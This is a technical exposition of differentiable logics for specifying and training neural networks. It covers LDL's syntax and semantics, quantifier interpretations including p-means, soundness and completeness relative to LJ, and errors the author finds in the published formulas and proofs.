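∀ (x : Vec 784) . (nearIn x x̂ ε) ⇒ ∀ (k : Index 10) . f x ! k ≤ f x ! c
```

This allows ties, since another class may have the same score as c. A specification can also mention more than one network, because Ξ can list several. Ślusarz and colleagues intend this for student-teacher training, in which one network learns to imitate another. With a student s and a teacher t, the formula ∀ (x : Vec 784) . nearOut (s x) (t x) δ requires their outputs to agree within δ on every image.

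LDL's main omission is time, as it has no "always" or "eventually". Quantifying over the positions in a vector can express some of the same requirements. If a vector s of type Vec 100 holds a signal at 100 moments, then ∀ (t : Index 100) . 0 ≤ s ! t requires the signal never to be negative. But a requirement such as "return to the charging station within the next four moments" needs positions such as t + 1 and t + 2, which have no type in LDL. So LDL includes the STL conjunction without the timed tasks for which Varnai and Dimarogonas designed it.

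LDL also has no loop for adding up the entries of a vector. Euclidean distance depends on a sum of squared differences, so for an image one would have to write out all 784 terms by hand. The L∞ distance is easier to express because it amounts to a separate condition on each position.

The repaired specification also shows that two helpers that differ only in their vector lengths need separate definitions, because n is a fixed number in every type Vec n. A language with dependent types can avoid this repetition by letting a type contain a variable for a value such as a length. *Vehicle* (2024) describes a specification language with dependent types at its core, and a tool that compiles specifications for both training and verification. Ślusarz and colleagues implemented LDL as an extension of this tool.

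In their 2024 Coq formalisation, Affeldt and colleagues removed lam, let and the quantifiers, leaving a smaller language in which they could study the connectives in isolation.

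## One interpretation function with replaceable parts, and its quantifiers

Ślusarz and colleagues write the interpretation of an LDL expression e as ⟦e⟧, labelled with the logic L and three semantic contexts, N, Q and Γ. These contexts supply what each name stands for, and without them an expression such as f x has no value. A typing context is not enough, because it records only a name's type, for example that f is a network with 784 inputs.

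### Contexts and shared clauses

The network context N assigns each network variable an actual function, such as a classifier built in PyTorch. The quantifier context Q assigns each variable under an infinite quantifier a random variable whose distribution supplies its values. The bound context Γ holds the current values of all bound variables in scope.

For the robustness specification, N contains the classifier f, and Q pairs x with a random vector of 784 numbers that represents the distribution of images. Γ starts empty and gains entries as the interpretation moves inwards. At the premise, bounded x x̂ ε, Γ holds the helper function and the values of ε, δ, x̂ and x.

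Many clauses of the interpretation function are the same for every logic:

⟦x⟧ = Γ[x]

⟦f⟧ = N[f]

⟦e₁ e₂⟧ = ⟦e₁⟧ applied to ⟦e₂⟧

⟦lam (x : τ) . e⟧ = the function that takes y to ⟦e⟧, with x = y added to Γ

The clause for let also adds a value to Γ. Vectors, lookups, + and × keep their usual meaning. Subtraction has neither a typing rule nor a clause, but the examples below use it with its usual meaning. Apart from the clause for networks, these clauses could belong to any functional programming language.

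### The parts each logic supplies

Each logic supplies the set of truth values and everything that produces or combines them:

| | DL2 | Gödel | STL_ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bool | −∞ to 0 | 0 to 1 | −∞ to ∞ |
| true | 0 | 1 | ∞ |
| false | −∞ | 0 | −∞ |
| not a | none | 1 − a | −a |
| a and b | a + b | min(a, b) | the conjunction of Varnai and Dimarogonas |
| a or b | −(a · b) | max(a, b) | the same, with the signs reversed before and after |
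| a implies b | none | max(1 − a, b) | none |
| r = s | −\|r − s\| | 1 − \|(r − s)/(r + s)\| | −\|r − s\| |
| r ≤ s | −max(r − s, 0) | 1 − max((r − s)/(r + s), 0) | s − r |

Where a logic has no implication of its own, "a implies b" means "(not a) or b". Some entries, such as DL2's value for false, were added in 2023 to fill gaps in the original definitions.

In the original DL2 of 2019, penalties ran from 0 to infinity, and larger penalties were worse. Ślusarz and colleagues negated them, so that a larger value means "closer to true" in all the logics. A single definition of "for every" as a kind of minimum then works for all of them, whereas the original DL2 would have needed a maximum. The product in "or" needs its own minus sign, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Training has to raise the new value, which is the same as lowering the original penalty.

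A small network shows the parts at work. Let f(x) = 3x, with x̂ = 0 and δ = 0.2, and take the requirement that the output changes by at most δ. With d = f(x) − f(x̂), the helper expresses this as −0.2 ≤ d ∧ d ≤ 0.2. The change d is 0.3 at x = 0.1, which breaks the requirement, and 0.15 at x = 0.05, which meets it. With ν = 1, the values are:

| | DL2, x = 0.1 | DL2, x = 0.05 | STL_ν, x = 0.1 | STL_ν, x = 0.05 |
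|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 ≤ d | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| d ≤ 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| both | −0.1 | 0 | −0.0998 | 0.0507 |

Both logics give the right verdict at both points, but they affect training differently at x = 0.05. If the weight 3 drops to 2, the DL2 value stays at 0, while the STL_ν value rises from 0.051 to 0.124. STL_ν therefore keeps rewarding a flatter network after the requirement holds. Gödel logic is missing from the table because its comparisons divide by r + s, which fails for negative numbers. At x = 0.05, it gives −0.2 ≤ 0.15 the value −6, far outside its domain.

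### Negation in DL2

LDL keeps DL2's method of pushing "not" inwards until it reaches the comparisons. Ślusarz and colleagues list eight rewriting rules for this. Two swap "and" and "or" as the negation passes through them, and six replace a comparison with its opposite. For example, "not (d ≤ 0.2)" becomes d > 0.2, whose penalty includes the constant ξ when the two sides are equal. The value of d > 0.2 is −0.05 at d = 0.15, −ξ at d = 0.2 and 0 at d = 0.3.

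The rules don't cover every expression that can be negated. Ślusarz and colleagues note that negation cannot pass through a lambda, so the rewriting is only a partial function. There is also no rule for a negated implication, a negated quantifier or a double negation, although the usual logical laws would supply one for each. These gaps matter for robustness because its premise, bounded x x̂ ε, applies a helper function to its inputs. None of the eight rules applies until the helper is replaced with its definition, and the "for every i" inside it with 784 conjuncts.

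### The DL2 robustness loss, recomputed

Ślusarz and colleagues work out the DL2 loss for the robustness specification as an example. The formula in the published proceedings has two errors besides the mismatched vector lengths. Deriving the loss from the definitions helps to find them.

P is the premise that x is within ε of x̂, and S is the conclusion that f(x) is within δ of f(x̂). The change in pixel i is d_i, and the change in output j is e_j.

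1. P ⇒ S becomes (not P) ∨ S.
2. P unfolds into two comparisons for each pixel, −ε ≤ d_i and d_i ≤ ε, which makes 1,568 comparisons joined by "and".
3. Pushing the negation inwards turns them into 1,568 strict comparisons, −ε > d_i and d_i > ε, joined by "or".
4. "Or" is a product with a minus sign, and "and" is a sum.

Leaving out the constant ξ, which matters only when a pixel lies exactly on the edge of the region, this gives

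⟦not P⟧ = −Π max(ε + d_i, 0) · max(ε − d_i, 0), over the 784 pixels

⟦S⟧ = −Σ ( max(−δ − e_j, 0) + max(e_j − δ, 0) ), over the 10 outputs

⟦P ⇒ S⟧ = −⟦not P⟧ · ⟦S⟧

The last line of the published formula contains −⟦P⟧ · ⟦S⟧, which is the translation of "P or S". According to the preceding text, the negation moves inwards to the comparisons, but the formula omits this negation. The second comparison in the helper is also wrong. It appears as max(a − d, 0), which is the penalty for a ≤ d, but the specification requires the reverse, max(d − a, 0).

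Either error changes whether the formula counts as true. If only the helper is repaired, ⟦P⟧ is 0 for every image within ε of x̂, so the product is 0 and the formula counts as true there regardless of the network's output. For an example with both errors, take the network f(x) = 3x again, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. At x = 0 the input and output are unchanged, so the implication holds, but the published formula gives −0.02. At x = 0.1 the output has moved by more than δ, but the formula gives 0, which means true.

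The corrected loss has the right sign everywhere but is still hardly usable. For f(x) = 3x, its value strictly inside the region is −(0.01 − x²) · max(3|x| − 0.2, 0). The first factor shrinks towards the edge of the region, where the violation is largest, so the value is lowest near x = 0.084, at about −0.00015, and then rises towards 0 at the edge. ξ applies only at x = 0.1, where the value jumps to −0.02ξ.

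The problem gets much worse with 784 pixels. Each pixel contributes a factor of at most ε² = 0.01 strictly inside the region, so the product is at most 10^(−1568). Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers below about 10^(−324), so it rounds the product to zero. A literal translation of the implication therefore gives a program no signal. This is a further reason to treat the premise as a search region, as Fischer and colleagues did.

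### Finite and infinite quantifiers

A quantifier in LDL is finite if its variable has the type Index n or Bool, and infinite if it has the type Real or Vec n. Ślusarz and colleagues interpret a finite "for every" by writing out one copy of the formula for each value and joining the copies with the logic's own "and". A finite "there is" uses "or". For ∀ (i : Index 3) . 0 ≤ v ! i, this gives

(0 ≤ v ! 0) ∧ (0 ≤ v ! 1) ∧ (0 ≤ v ! 2)

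In DL2 the value is the negated sum of the three penalties, and in Gödel logic it is the smallest of the three values. In STL_ν, all the copies have to go into one conjunction because grouping them differently can change the value.

For Bool, the copies cover only the values for true and false, even in a logic with values between them. Gödel logic gives ∀ (b : Bool) . b ∨ ¬b the value 1 because b ∨ ¬b is 1 at both b = 0 and b = 1, although it would be only 0.5 at b = 0.5.

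Nobody can write out a copy for each of infinitely many images. Ślusarz and colleagues start from the fact that the formula inside the quantifier has a value for each x, which makes it a function g(x). Let x_min be a point where g is smallest, B_γ the ball of radius γ around that point, and p(x) the probability density of the random variable that Q assigns to x. They then define the minimised expected value as

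E_min[g(X)] = lim (γ → 0) ∫ over B_γ of p(x) g(x) dx

and interpret ∀ as E_min. The maximised expected value, E_max, uses a ball around the point where g is largest and interprets ∃. Since the result is again a number in the logic, quantifiers can stand inside one another to any depth.

### What the limit yields

The following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose the density never exceeds M and g stays between −K and K near x_min. Then the integral over the ball lies between −MKV and MKV, where V is the ball's volume. As γ goes to 0, V goes to 0, so the integral also goes to 0 for every such g.

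For f(x) = 3x again, with x spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the density is 5. The DL2 value g of "the output changes by at most 0.2" is lowest at x = 0.1, where it equals −0.1. The integral over the ball of radius γ around that point is about −0.0043 for γ = 0.01 and −0.0005 for γ = 0.001, and it tends to 0 as γ shrinks.

Taken literally, the definition would assign zero to every "for every" formula over an infinite domain whose body has bounded values. Zero means true in DL2, so even ∀ (x : Real) . 1 ≤ 0 would be true. In Gödel logic, zero means completely false, so ∀ (x : Real) . 1 ≤ 2 would be false. In STL_ν, zero is the border between true and false.

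The proofs rely on a different meaning of the quantifiers. In the case for ∀ in Gödel logic, Ślusarz and colleagues argue that if the quantified formula has the value 1, then the formula inside has the value 1 for every input. This follows if ∀ is a minimum, but not if it is the printed limit. Elsewhere, they also describe the quantifiers as global minima and maxima. One preprint version keeps γ fixed (at 0.1 in the example) instead of letting it shrink, so the result is no longer always zero, but it still depends on the volume of the ball.

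The natural fix is to divide the integral by the probability of the ball, which gives the average of g over the ball. If g is continuous at x_min and every ball around x_min has positive probability, this average tends to g(x_min) as the ball shrinks, which is −0.1 in the example. This limit is the global minimum of g and doesn't depend on the distribution, so an image that almost never occurs counts as much as a common one.

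Ślusarz and colleagues considered using the global minimum directly. They chose an expectation because DL2's training loss involves one, and they wanted DL2's treatment to be a special case of theirs. But that kind of training averages the loss over the images x̂ in the dataset and searches for the worst x for each image. Their definition puts the distribution on x instead, where it has no effect because only the worst x counts.

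Even the repaired limit can differ from the minimum when g has a jump. In DL2, the formula x ≠ 0.5 has the value −ξ at x = 0.5 and 0 everywhere else. The average over any ball is 0, since a single point has probability 0 under a density. So ∀ (x : Real) . x ≠ 0.5 evaluates to true, although it is false. g may also have no minimum. The DL2 value of x ≤ 3 keeps falling as x grows, so there is no x_min to put a ball around.

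Many-valued logics usually avoid that difficulty with the infimum, the largest number that no value falls below. *New foundations of reasoning via real-valued first-order logics* (2022) calls the infimum and its counterpart, the supremum, the customary readings of "for every" and "there is". In DL2 this would still leave two kinds of "for every". If a condition fails by 0.1 at ten positions in a vector, a finite quantifier adds the failures and gives −1. If it fails by up to 0.1 across an interval of real numbers, an infinite quantifier takes the infimum and gives −0.1.

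### Why only Gödel's connectives commute

In ordinary logic, "every x satisfies A and B" means the same as "every x satisfies A, and every x satisfies B". Ślusarz and colleagues call the corresponding equation between values quantifier commutativity:

⟦∀x . (A ∧ B)⟧ = ⟦(∀x . A) ∧ (∀x . B)⟧

When "for every" is a global minimum, Gödel's is the only one of the six logics that satisfies this equation. The left-hand side applies "and" to the values of A and B at the same x. The right-hand side applies it to the lowest value of A and the lowest value of B, which may occur at different points. The two sides are still equal if "and" is also a minimum, because the order of taking minimums doesn't change the result.

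Suppose that x runs from 0 to 1, and that A rises steadily from 0.5 to 1 while B falls from 1 to 0.5. For DL2, whose values cannot be positive, subtract 1 from both. With p = 2 for Yager logic and ν = 1 for STL_ν, the two sides are:

| Logic | ∀x . (A ∧ B) | (∀x . A) ∧ (∀x . B) |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.5 | 0 |
| Yager | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Product | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| STL_ν | 0.63 | 0.5 |
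| DL2 | −0.5 | −1 |

STL_∞, which the comparison of 2023 did not include, would also pass, since its conjunction is the minimum.

The two sides always agree on whether the formula is fully true, or positive in STL_ν, because both require A and B to hold at every x. But they give different losses, so splitting a specification into two quantified parts changes the numbers used in training. It also requires a separate search for the worst input of each part. Ślusarz and colleagues left finding quantifiers that commute with the other logics' connectives as an open challenge.

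### Means as quantifiers

Gödel logic is an awkward choice for training because its "and" takes the minimum, which passes the gradient to a single conjunct. In *Quantifiers for Quantitative Logics in Coq*, Marulanda-Giraldo, Komendantskaya and colleagues write that, among several known fuzzy logics, only Gödel's has a sound and complete first-order version, but that its connectives do not suit gradient descent because they lack continuity. The standard Gödel implication is discontinuous, but the minimum and maximum used for "and" and "or" are continuous, though not differentiable where their arguments are equal.

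Their project builds on a proposal by Capucci (2024), in *On Quantifiers for Quantitative Reasoning*, to use averages as quantifiers. Truth values run from 0 to infinity, and "not a" is 1/a, so that 1 is its own negation. For a function f on a probability space, the p-mean is

⟨f⟩_p = ( ∫ f^p dP )^(1/p)

which is the ordinary average for p = 1. "There is", written ∃^p, is the p-mean, and "for every", written ∀^p, is the mean with exponent −p. At p = 0 both are the geometric mean. At p = ∞, they are the essential supremum and infimum, the largest and smallest values once one ignores sets of probability zero. If f is 0.5 for half of the inputs and 2 for the other half, the quantifiers have these values:

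| p | ∀^p | ∃^p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 1.87 |
| ∞ | 0.5 | 2 |

So p sets how much weight the worst inputs have. For every finite p, the result also depends on the distribution. For example, if only a tenth of the inputs have the value 0.5, ∀¹ rises from 0.8 to about 1.54.

Capucci also relates these values to numbers that one adds instead of multiplying, by taking minus the logarithm. If L is minus the logarithm of f, then for positive p, ∀^p turns into

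(1/p) · log( average of e^(pL) )

which is a smooth version of the largest loss. Every input has some influence on it, and the worst inputs have the most.

Several familiar laws hold for these quantifiers when the values are neither 0 nor infinite. "Every x satisfies A" has the same value as "there is no x that fails A". If φ does not depend on x, then "φ implies that every x satisfies A" equals "for every x, φ implies A". The second law holds because "a implies b" is b/a and a constant factor can move out of a p-mean.

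Capucci started from softmax, the operation that turns a network's scores into probabilities. The sentence "for every s, φ(s) implies φ(x)" means that x does at least as well as everything else. With ∀¹, its value is φ(x) divided by the average of φ, which is softmax up to a constant factor when φ is the exponential of the score. With ∀^∞, the same sentence has the value φ(x) divided by the largest value of φ, which picks out the maximum because it equals 1 exactly when x has the highest score.

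These means also partly meet the challenge of 2023. They commute with a matching "and", the harmonic p-sum (a^(−p) + b^(−p))^(−1/p). Raising both sides of the commutativity equation to the power −p leaves averages of sums on one side and sums of averages on the other, and these are equal. However, "A and A" no longer has the same value as "A". For example, with p = 1, two conjuncts of 0.8 give 0.4. Multiplication, which Marulanda-Giraldo and colleagues use for "or" in their example language, doesn't commute with the means. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) includes p-sums in its rules of proof.

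A soft "for every" is also more lenient than the usual one. Capucci shows that any consistent threshold for counting a value as true must be at least 1. Suppose the threshold is 1, and A has the value 0.6 for half of the inputs and 3 for the other half. The harmonic mean is 1, so ∀¹x . A counts as true even though A is below the threshold for half of the inputs. If only infinity counts as true, A can fail only on a set of inputs with probability zero, but no finite amount of evidence is enough.

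### The work in Rocq

The 2024 formalisation left out quantifiers, and p-means need more mathematics than the connectives did. The analysis library already contained probability spaces and the Lebesgue integral. Marulanda-Giraldo and colleagues added the geometric mean and the essential infimum, extended the existing definitions of the p-mean and the essential supremum to functions that can take infinite values, and stated ten properties that they were working to prove. They still had to generalise Hölder's inequalities, which are standard bounds on integrals of products, to functions of this kind. They also found a bug in the library's encoding of powers.

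Some of the ten properties need extra conditions. The first states that ⟨f⟩_1 is the expected value of f, and it allows f to be negative. The definition of ⟨f⟩_1 takes absolute values, so the constant function −1 gets a mean of 1 instead of −1. This is harmless in a logic without negative values, but the property can't be proved in Rocq without the condition that f is non-negative.

Another is that restricting f to a subset of the inputs never raises its p-mean. This fails in the example with the values 0.5 and 2, where the inputs with the value 2 have a mean of 2 on their own, above the 1.25 for all inputs. Keeping the original probabilities instead of rescaling them to the subset makes the property hold for positive p, but it still fails for negative p, which the quantifier "for every" uses. At p = −1, the restricted mean is 4 and the full mean is 0.8.

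The later paper *Quantifiers for Differentiable Logics in Rocq* (Marulanda-Giraldo, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) comes from a symposium held in July 2025. Its abstract still lists the soundness and completeness of the resulting logics among the aims.

Completeness also requires a system of proof rules, and Capucci had none for these quantifiers. The paper describes two failed attempts to fit them into a hyperdoctrine, a structure from category theory that characterises quantifiers by how they interact with substitution. In an ordinary hyperdoctrine, a premise entails "every x satisfies A" exactly when it entails A for an arbitrary x. The lenient example breaks this rule, because a premise with the value 1 is no truer than ∀¹x . A but is truer than A at half of the inputs. Capucci attributes both failures to the surrounding theory's idempotency, the principle that repeating a statement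 adds nothing. In a December 2025 talk, *A Second Taste of Quantitative Logic*, Capucci set out to sketch a modified hyperdoctrine as the intended semantics for a first-order quantitative linear logic.

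## What the 2023 paper proved by hand

Ślusarz and colleagues first prove type soundness, which connects LDL's typing rules to its interpretation function. If an expression e has type τ, and the contexts N, Q and Γ supply values of the right kind for the names in e, then the value of e belongs to the set of values for τ. For example, the value of an expression of type Real is always a real number, and if f is a digit classifier, the value of f x is a list of ten numbers.

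The proof is by induction on the typing rules. It assumes the claim for the parts of an expression and derives it for the whole. For an application e₁ e₂, the value of e₁ is a function from the values for τ₁ to the values for τ₂, and the value of e₂ is one of the values for τ₁, so applying the first to the second gives a value for τ₂. The theorem does not show that an interpretation reflects whether formulas are true, because an interpretation that gave every formula the value 1 would also satisfy it.

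The proof is weakest in its treatment of the type Bool. Ślusarz and colleagues write that Bool's interpretation is always a set of real numbers and doesn't affect the proof, but their domains for DL2 and STL_ν include infinite values. The theorem also needs every comparison and connective to return a value in its logic's domain. Ślusarz and colleagues treat this as true by definition, but the published Gödel comparison returns values outside its domain for some negative numbers. The printed proof has no cases for lookups or quantifiers.

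### Provability in place of truth

Earlier work compared differentiable logics with ordinary two-valued logic. If a formula has no quantifiers, we can tell whether it is true by checking its comparisons and combining the results. No such procedure exists in general for formulas that begin with "for every real number x", so Ślusarz and colleagues looked for another standard. They mention Kripke semantics, which defines truth through a structure of possible states, but choose provability in LJ, Gerhard Gentzen's system of proof rules for intuitionistic logic.

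LJ's advantage is that it has a few rules for each connective, which an induction can match case by case. Undecidability alone doesn't require this choice, because a theorem can state that every formula with the value for true is true without giving a way to find out which formulas are true, and provability in first-order logic is also undecidable.

LJ derives sequents. The sequent H ⊢ A means that A follows from the list of assumptions H. With nothing on the left, ⊢ A means that A is provable outright. With nothing on the right, A ⊢ means that A leads to a contradiction. Three of the rules are

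```
 H ⊢ A     H ⊢ B
------------------ (∧-R)
    H ⊢ A ∧ B

  H, A ⊢
---------- (¬-R)
  H ⊢ ¬A

  H ⊢ A
---------- (¬-L)
  H, ¬A ⊢
```

The first rule combines a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of "A and B". The second gives a proof of "not A" if A leads to a contradiction. The third derives a contradiction from "not A" if A is provable. Ślusarz and colleagues add a rule for arithmetic, which relies on an oracle that compares any two real numbers. A proof can then replace a true comparison with ⊤ (true) and a false one with ⊥ (false).

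They then define two properties of a logic L:

- L is sound if ⟦e⟧ = ⟦⊤⟧ implies ⊢ e, for every formula e and all contexts.
- L is complete if ⊢ e implies ⟦e⟧ = ⟦⊤⟧, for every formula e and all contexts.

A logic is sound if every formula that reaches the value for true is provable. It is complete if every provable formula reaches that value, in which case training has nothing left to correct.

The words "all contexts" make the first definition too strong. The formula x ≤ 5 has the value 1 in Gödel logic when the context sets x to 3. Soundness would then require a proof of x ≤ 5 for an arbitrary x, and LJ could derive 7 ≤ 5 from such a proof. The definition has to cover only closed formulas, in which a quantifier binds every variable.

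### The paired induction for Gödel logic

To show that Gödel logic is sound, Ślusarz and colleagues prove two statements together:

1. If A has the value 1, then ⊢ A.
2. If A has the value 0, then A ⊢.

The first statement is soundness, but proving it for negation requires the second. The value of "not A" is 1 minus the value of A, so "not A" is fully true when A is fully false, and the first statement doesn't cover that case.

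**Comparison.** If r ≤ s has the value 1, then r is at most s. The oracle confirms this, and the arithmetic rule gives ⊢ r ≤ s. If r ≤ s has the value 0, then r is greater than s, and the same rule gives r ≤ s ⊢.

**Negation.** If ¬A has value 1, then A has value 0. The second statement gives A ⊢, and the rule ¬-R turns this into ⊢ ¬A. If ¬A has value 0, then A has value 1. The first statement gives ⊢ A, and the rule ¬-L turns this into ¬A ⊢.

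**Conjunction.** If the minimum of the values of A and B is 1, both values are 1, so A and B are both provable and ∧-R gives ⊢ A ∧ B. If the minimum is 0, at least one conjunct has value 0 and leads to a contradiction, so A ∧ B does too.

In the example ¬(5 ≤ 0 ∧ 3 ≤ 5), the published comparison gives 5 ≤ 0 the value 1 − 5/5 = 0 and 3 ≤ 5 the value 1, so the conjunction is 0 and its negation is 1. Following the cases from the inside out produces a proof that derives first 5 ≤ 0 ⊢, then (5 ≤ 0 ∧ 3 ≤ 5) ⊢, and finally ⊢ ¬(5 ≤ 0 ∧ 3 ≤ 5).

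The comparison case depends on the formula for ≤. With the published fraction, (r − s)/(r + s), it fails for negative numbers. For example, −1 ≤ −3 is false, but the fraction is 2/(−4), which is negative, so the value is 1. The theorem therefore doesn't hold for the published definitions unless the numbers compared are positive. One preprint version avoids this error by replacing the fraction with the hyperbolic tangent of the difference. But the hyperbolic tangent never reaches 1, so in that version a false comparison never gets the value 0, and the second statement never applies to such a comparison.

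The case for ∀ is harder. If ∀ is a minimum and ∀x . A has the value 1, then A has the value 1 for every x. The induction then gives a separate proof for each number, but LJ's rule for ∀ requires one proof that works for an arbitrary x. For example, to prove ∀ (x : Real) . 0 ≤ x × x, the oracle can confirm 0 ≤ 4, 0 ≤ 2.25 and every other instance, but it can't settle 0 ≤ x × x while x is a variable, because it only compares numbers. The printed proof moves from the instances to the general statement without comment. A rule that accepts one proof per real number would close this gap, but proofs using it would be infinitely large.

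The proof also has no case for "or", but one is easy to add for Gödel logic, where "or" is the maximum of two values. The maximum is 1 only if one of the values is 1, and 0 only if both are 0.

The same proof works for product logic, with multiplication in place of the minimum, because a · b is 1 only if both factors are 1. DL2 has no operation for "not", so the first statement is enough. Its values are never positive, so a sum of them is 0 only if each is 0. This theorem leaves out negation and implication, so it applies to the robustness formula only after someone has rewritten the implication.

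### Where the induction breaks for Łukasiewicz logic

In Gödel logic, "A implies B" has the value max(1 − a, b), where a and b are the values of A and B. This is 1 only if a is 0 or b is 1, and the induction can continue from either. The Łukasiewicz implication is min(1 − a + b, 1), which is 1 whenever a is at most b. If a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, the implication counts as fully true, but the induction cannot continue because neither of the two statements applies to A or B, whose values are neither 0 nor 1. Yager logic, which includes Łukasiewicz logic as a special case, has the same problem. Ślusarz and colleagues left other approaches to the soundness of both logics for future work.

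The missing case for "or" shows that no other approach can succeed under these definitions. The published comparison gives 5 ≤ 3 the value 0.75. The Łukasiewicz "or" adds the two values and caps the sum at 1, so the false formula "5 ≤ 3 or 5 ≤ 3" gets 1, the value for true. Yager logic with p = 2 also gives it 1. The formula contains neither negation nor implication, yet an appendix to the 2023 paper describes Łukasiewicz logic as sound if one excludes either of them.

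The result for Gödel logic depends on the choice of implication. In 2026, Affeldt and colleagues switched to the standard Gödel implication, in which a → b is 1 whenever a is at most b. The 2023 induction would also fail for this implication.

### Provable but not fully true

Ślusarz and colleagues show that Gödel logic is incomplete with the formula ¬(5 ≤ 3). Its proof in LJ takes two steps:

```
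     ⊥ ⊢
-------------- (arithmetic)
   5 ≤ 3 ⊢
-------------- (¬-R)
  ⊢ ¬(5 ≤ 3)
```

The value of 5 ≤ 3 is 1 − (5 − 3)/(5 + 3) = 0.75, so its negation has the value 0.25, well below 1. With the hyperbolic tangent, the negation has the value 0.96, still below 1.

The cause is the grading that makes these logics useful for training. A false comparison that is nearly true gets a value above 0, and its negation falls short of 1 by the same amount. Ślusarz and colleagues note that all the fuzzy logics share this problem. It also affects implications with a false premise. "5 ≤ 3 implies 6 ≤ 4" is provable, but its Gödel value is max(0.25, 0.8) = 0.8. The premise of the robustness formula is false for every image outside the ε-region, so even a perfectly robust network may not get the value 1. Training may then keep adjusting the network's outputs for images that the specification doesn't cover.

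The paper's heading for DL2 is "sound and incomplete", but the text below it leaves out completeness because DL2 lacks some of the connectives. DL2 is, however, complete for formulas that join comparisons with "and" and "or". LJ with the arithmetic rule proves such formulas only if they are true, and Fischer and colleagues had already shown that the penalty is zero whenever they are true.

### Infinity as the value for true

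The definition of soundness refers to a single value, ⟦⊤⟧. This suits the fuzzy logics and DL2, but in STL_ν a range of numbers counts as true, and Varnai and Dimarogonas never assigned a number to ⊤. Ślusarz and colleagues tried ∞, the top of the range.

With that choice the proof is valid but vacuous, because no comparison has the value ∞. For example, 3 ≤ 5 has the value 2 and 3 = 3 has the value 0.

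Ślusarz and colleagues considered giving every true comparison the value ∞ and every false one −∞. This would make soundness a meaningful property, but the loss would no longer be continuous. They rejected the idea because this conjunction was designed to be continuous and smooth, and they listed STL_ν as neither sound nor complete. In 2024, Affeldt and colleagues used ranges of values instead.

### The table of properties

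Besides soundness, Ślusarz and colleagues compare the logics on seven properties, most of which concern conjunction ("and"). Conjunction is commutative if the order of the conjuncts doesn't affect the result, associative if their grouping doesn't, and idempotent if "A and A" has the same value as A. It is scale-invariant if multiplying all the conjuncts by a positive number multiplies the result by the same number. It is weakly smooth if it is continuous everywhere and its gradient is continuous wherever one conjunct is smaller than all the others.

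The preprint's table contains the following claims. An entry marked c has a citation to earlier work, and one marked p has a proof in the paper. An asterisk means the claim holds for the connectives but not once comparisons are included.

| Logic | Weak smoothness | Shadow-lifting | Scale invariance | Idempotence | Commutativity | Associativity | Quantifier commutativity | Soundness relative to LJ |
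|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | yes* | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes (p) |
| Gödel | no | no | yes | yes (c) | yes (c) | yes (c) | yes | yes (p) |
| Łukasiewicz | no | no | no | no (c) | yes (c) | yes (c) | no | no |
| Yager | no | no | no | no (c) | yes (c) | yes (c) | no | no |
| Product | yes* | yes | no | no (c) | yes (c) | yes (c) | no | yes (p) |
| STL_ν | yes | yes (c) | yes (c) | yes (c) | yes (c) | no (c) | no | no |

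Of the 48 entries, 17 have a citation and three have a proof. The other 28 have only short explanations, most of them in an appendix. Many are easy to confirm, such as the scale invariance of DL2, where doubling every number doubles the sum. Three entries for soundness are negative, those for Łukasiewicz and Yager logic because an attempted proof failed, and the one for STL_ν because it lacked a suitable value for true.

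At least one of the explained entries doesn't follow from the definition. The Gödel conjunction is weakly smooth as defined, because where a single conjunct is the smallest, the minimum equals that conjunct and its gradient there is constant. The entry should therefore be "yes*", as for DL2, but the appendix says that the minimum rules out smoothness in Gödel logic. Varnai and Dimarogonas had made the same mistake about the minimum in their table.

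The entry for STL_ν under shadow-lifting is correct only under the original definition, which requires a positive slope where all the conjuncts have the same value. The 2023 paper omits the equal-value condition and requires a positive slope wherever the conjuncts are nonzero. STL_ν doesn't meet that requirement, since when the conjuncts are −1 and 2, raising the 2 lowers the result.

Affeldt and colleagues later checked part of this table in Coq and found errors in the hand proofs. In both 2024 and 2026, they left weak smoothness and scale invariance for future work.

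### Associative, idempotent and shadow-lifting at once

Each logic in the table lacks at least one of these three properties. DL2 and product logic lack idempotence, Gödel logic lacks shadow-lifting, and STL_ν lacks associativity. Łukasiewicz and Yager logic lack two of the three. Varnai and Dimarogonas had claimed that no conjunction can have all three.

The 2023 paper supports the claim by comparing triples such as (1, 1, 1.1) and (1, 1.1, 1.1) in a two-sentence remark, not in a numbered proposition. The argument needs idempotence, which the remark doesn't mention. Without idempotence the claim is false, because addition in DL2 is associative and shadow-lifting.

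The argument also assumes that shadow-lifting gives the second triple a higher value, which the definition alone doesn't guarantee. Shadow-lifting describes the slope as one conjunct changes, starting from equal values. In the second triple two conjuncts have risen together, and their separate slopes predict the combined effect only if the conjunction is differentiable at the starting point.

Later papers disagree about the claim's status. Ślusarz and colleagues write that the proof "fails within LDL", without saying where, and call the claim a conjecture. Affeldt and colleagues' 2024 paper describes the claim as proved in one section and as conjectured in another. Their 2026 paper twice cites it as proved.

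None of these papers mentions a machine-checked proof of the claim. The claim doesn't appear in the 2024 paper's table of formalised properties or list of files, or among the additions listed in the 2026 paper. The code is more than 4,000 lines long, so it could still contain an unlisted lemma that covers the claim.

The claim is nevertheless true, and a short argument that is in none of the papers proves it. Fix a nonzero value ρ and let g(t) be the value of "ρ and t". By associativity and idempotence,

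g(g(t)) = ρ ∧ (ρ ∧ t) = (ρ ∧ ρ) ∧ t = ρ ∧ t = g(t)

so applying g twice is the same as applying it once. Let s be the slope of g at t = ρ. Since g(ρ) = ρ, the chain rule gives s · s = s. Shadow-lifting requires s to be positive, so s = 1. The same reasoning gives a slope of 1 for the other conjunct. Now raise both conjuncts from ρ by a small amount h. By idempotence the conjunction rises by h, but if it is differentiable there, two slopes of 1 make it rise by about 2h, which is a contradiction.

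For STL_ν, each of the two slopes is 1/2. They add up to 1, as idempotence requires, but associativity would require each slope to be 1.

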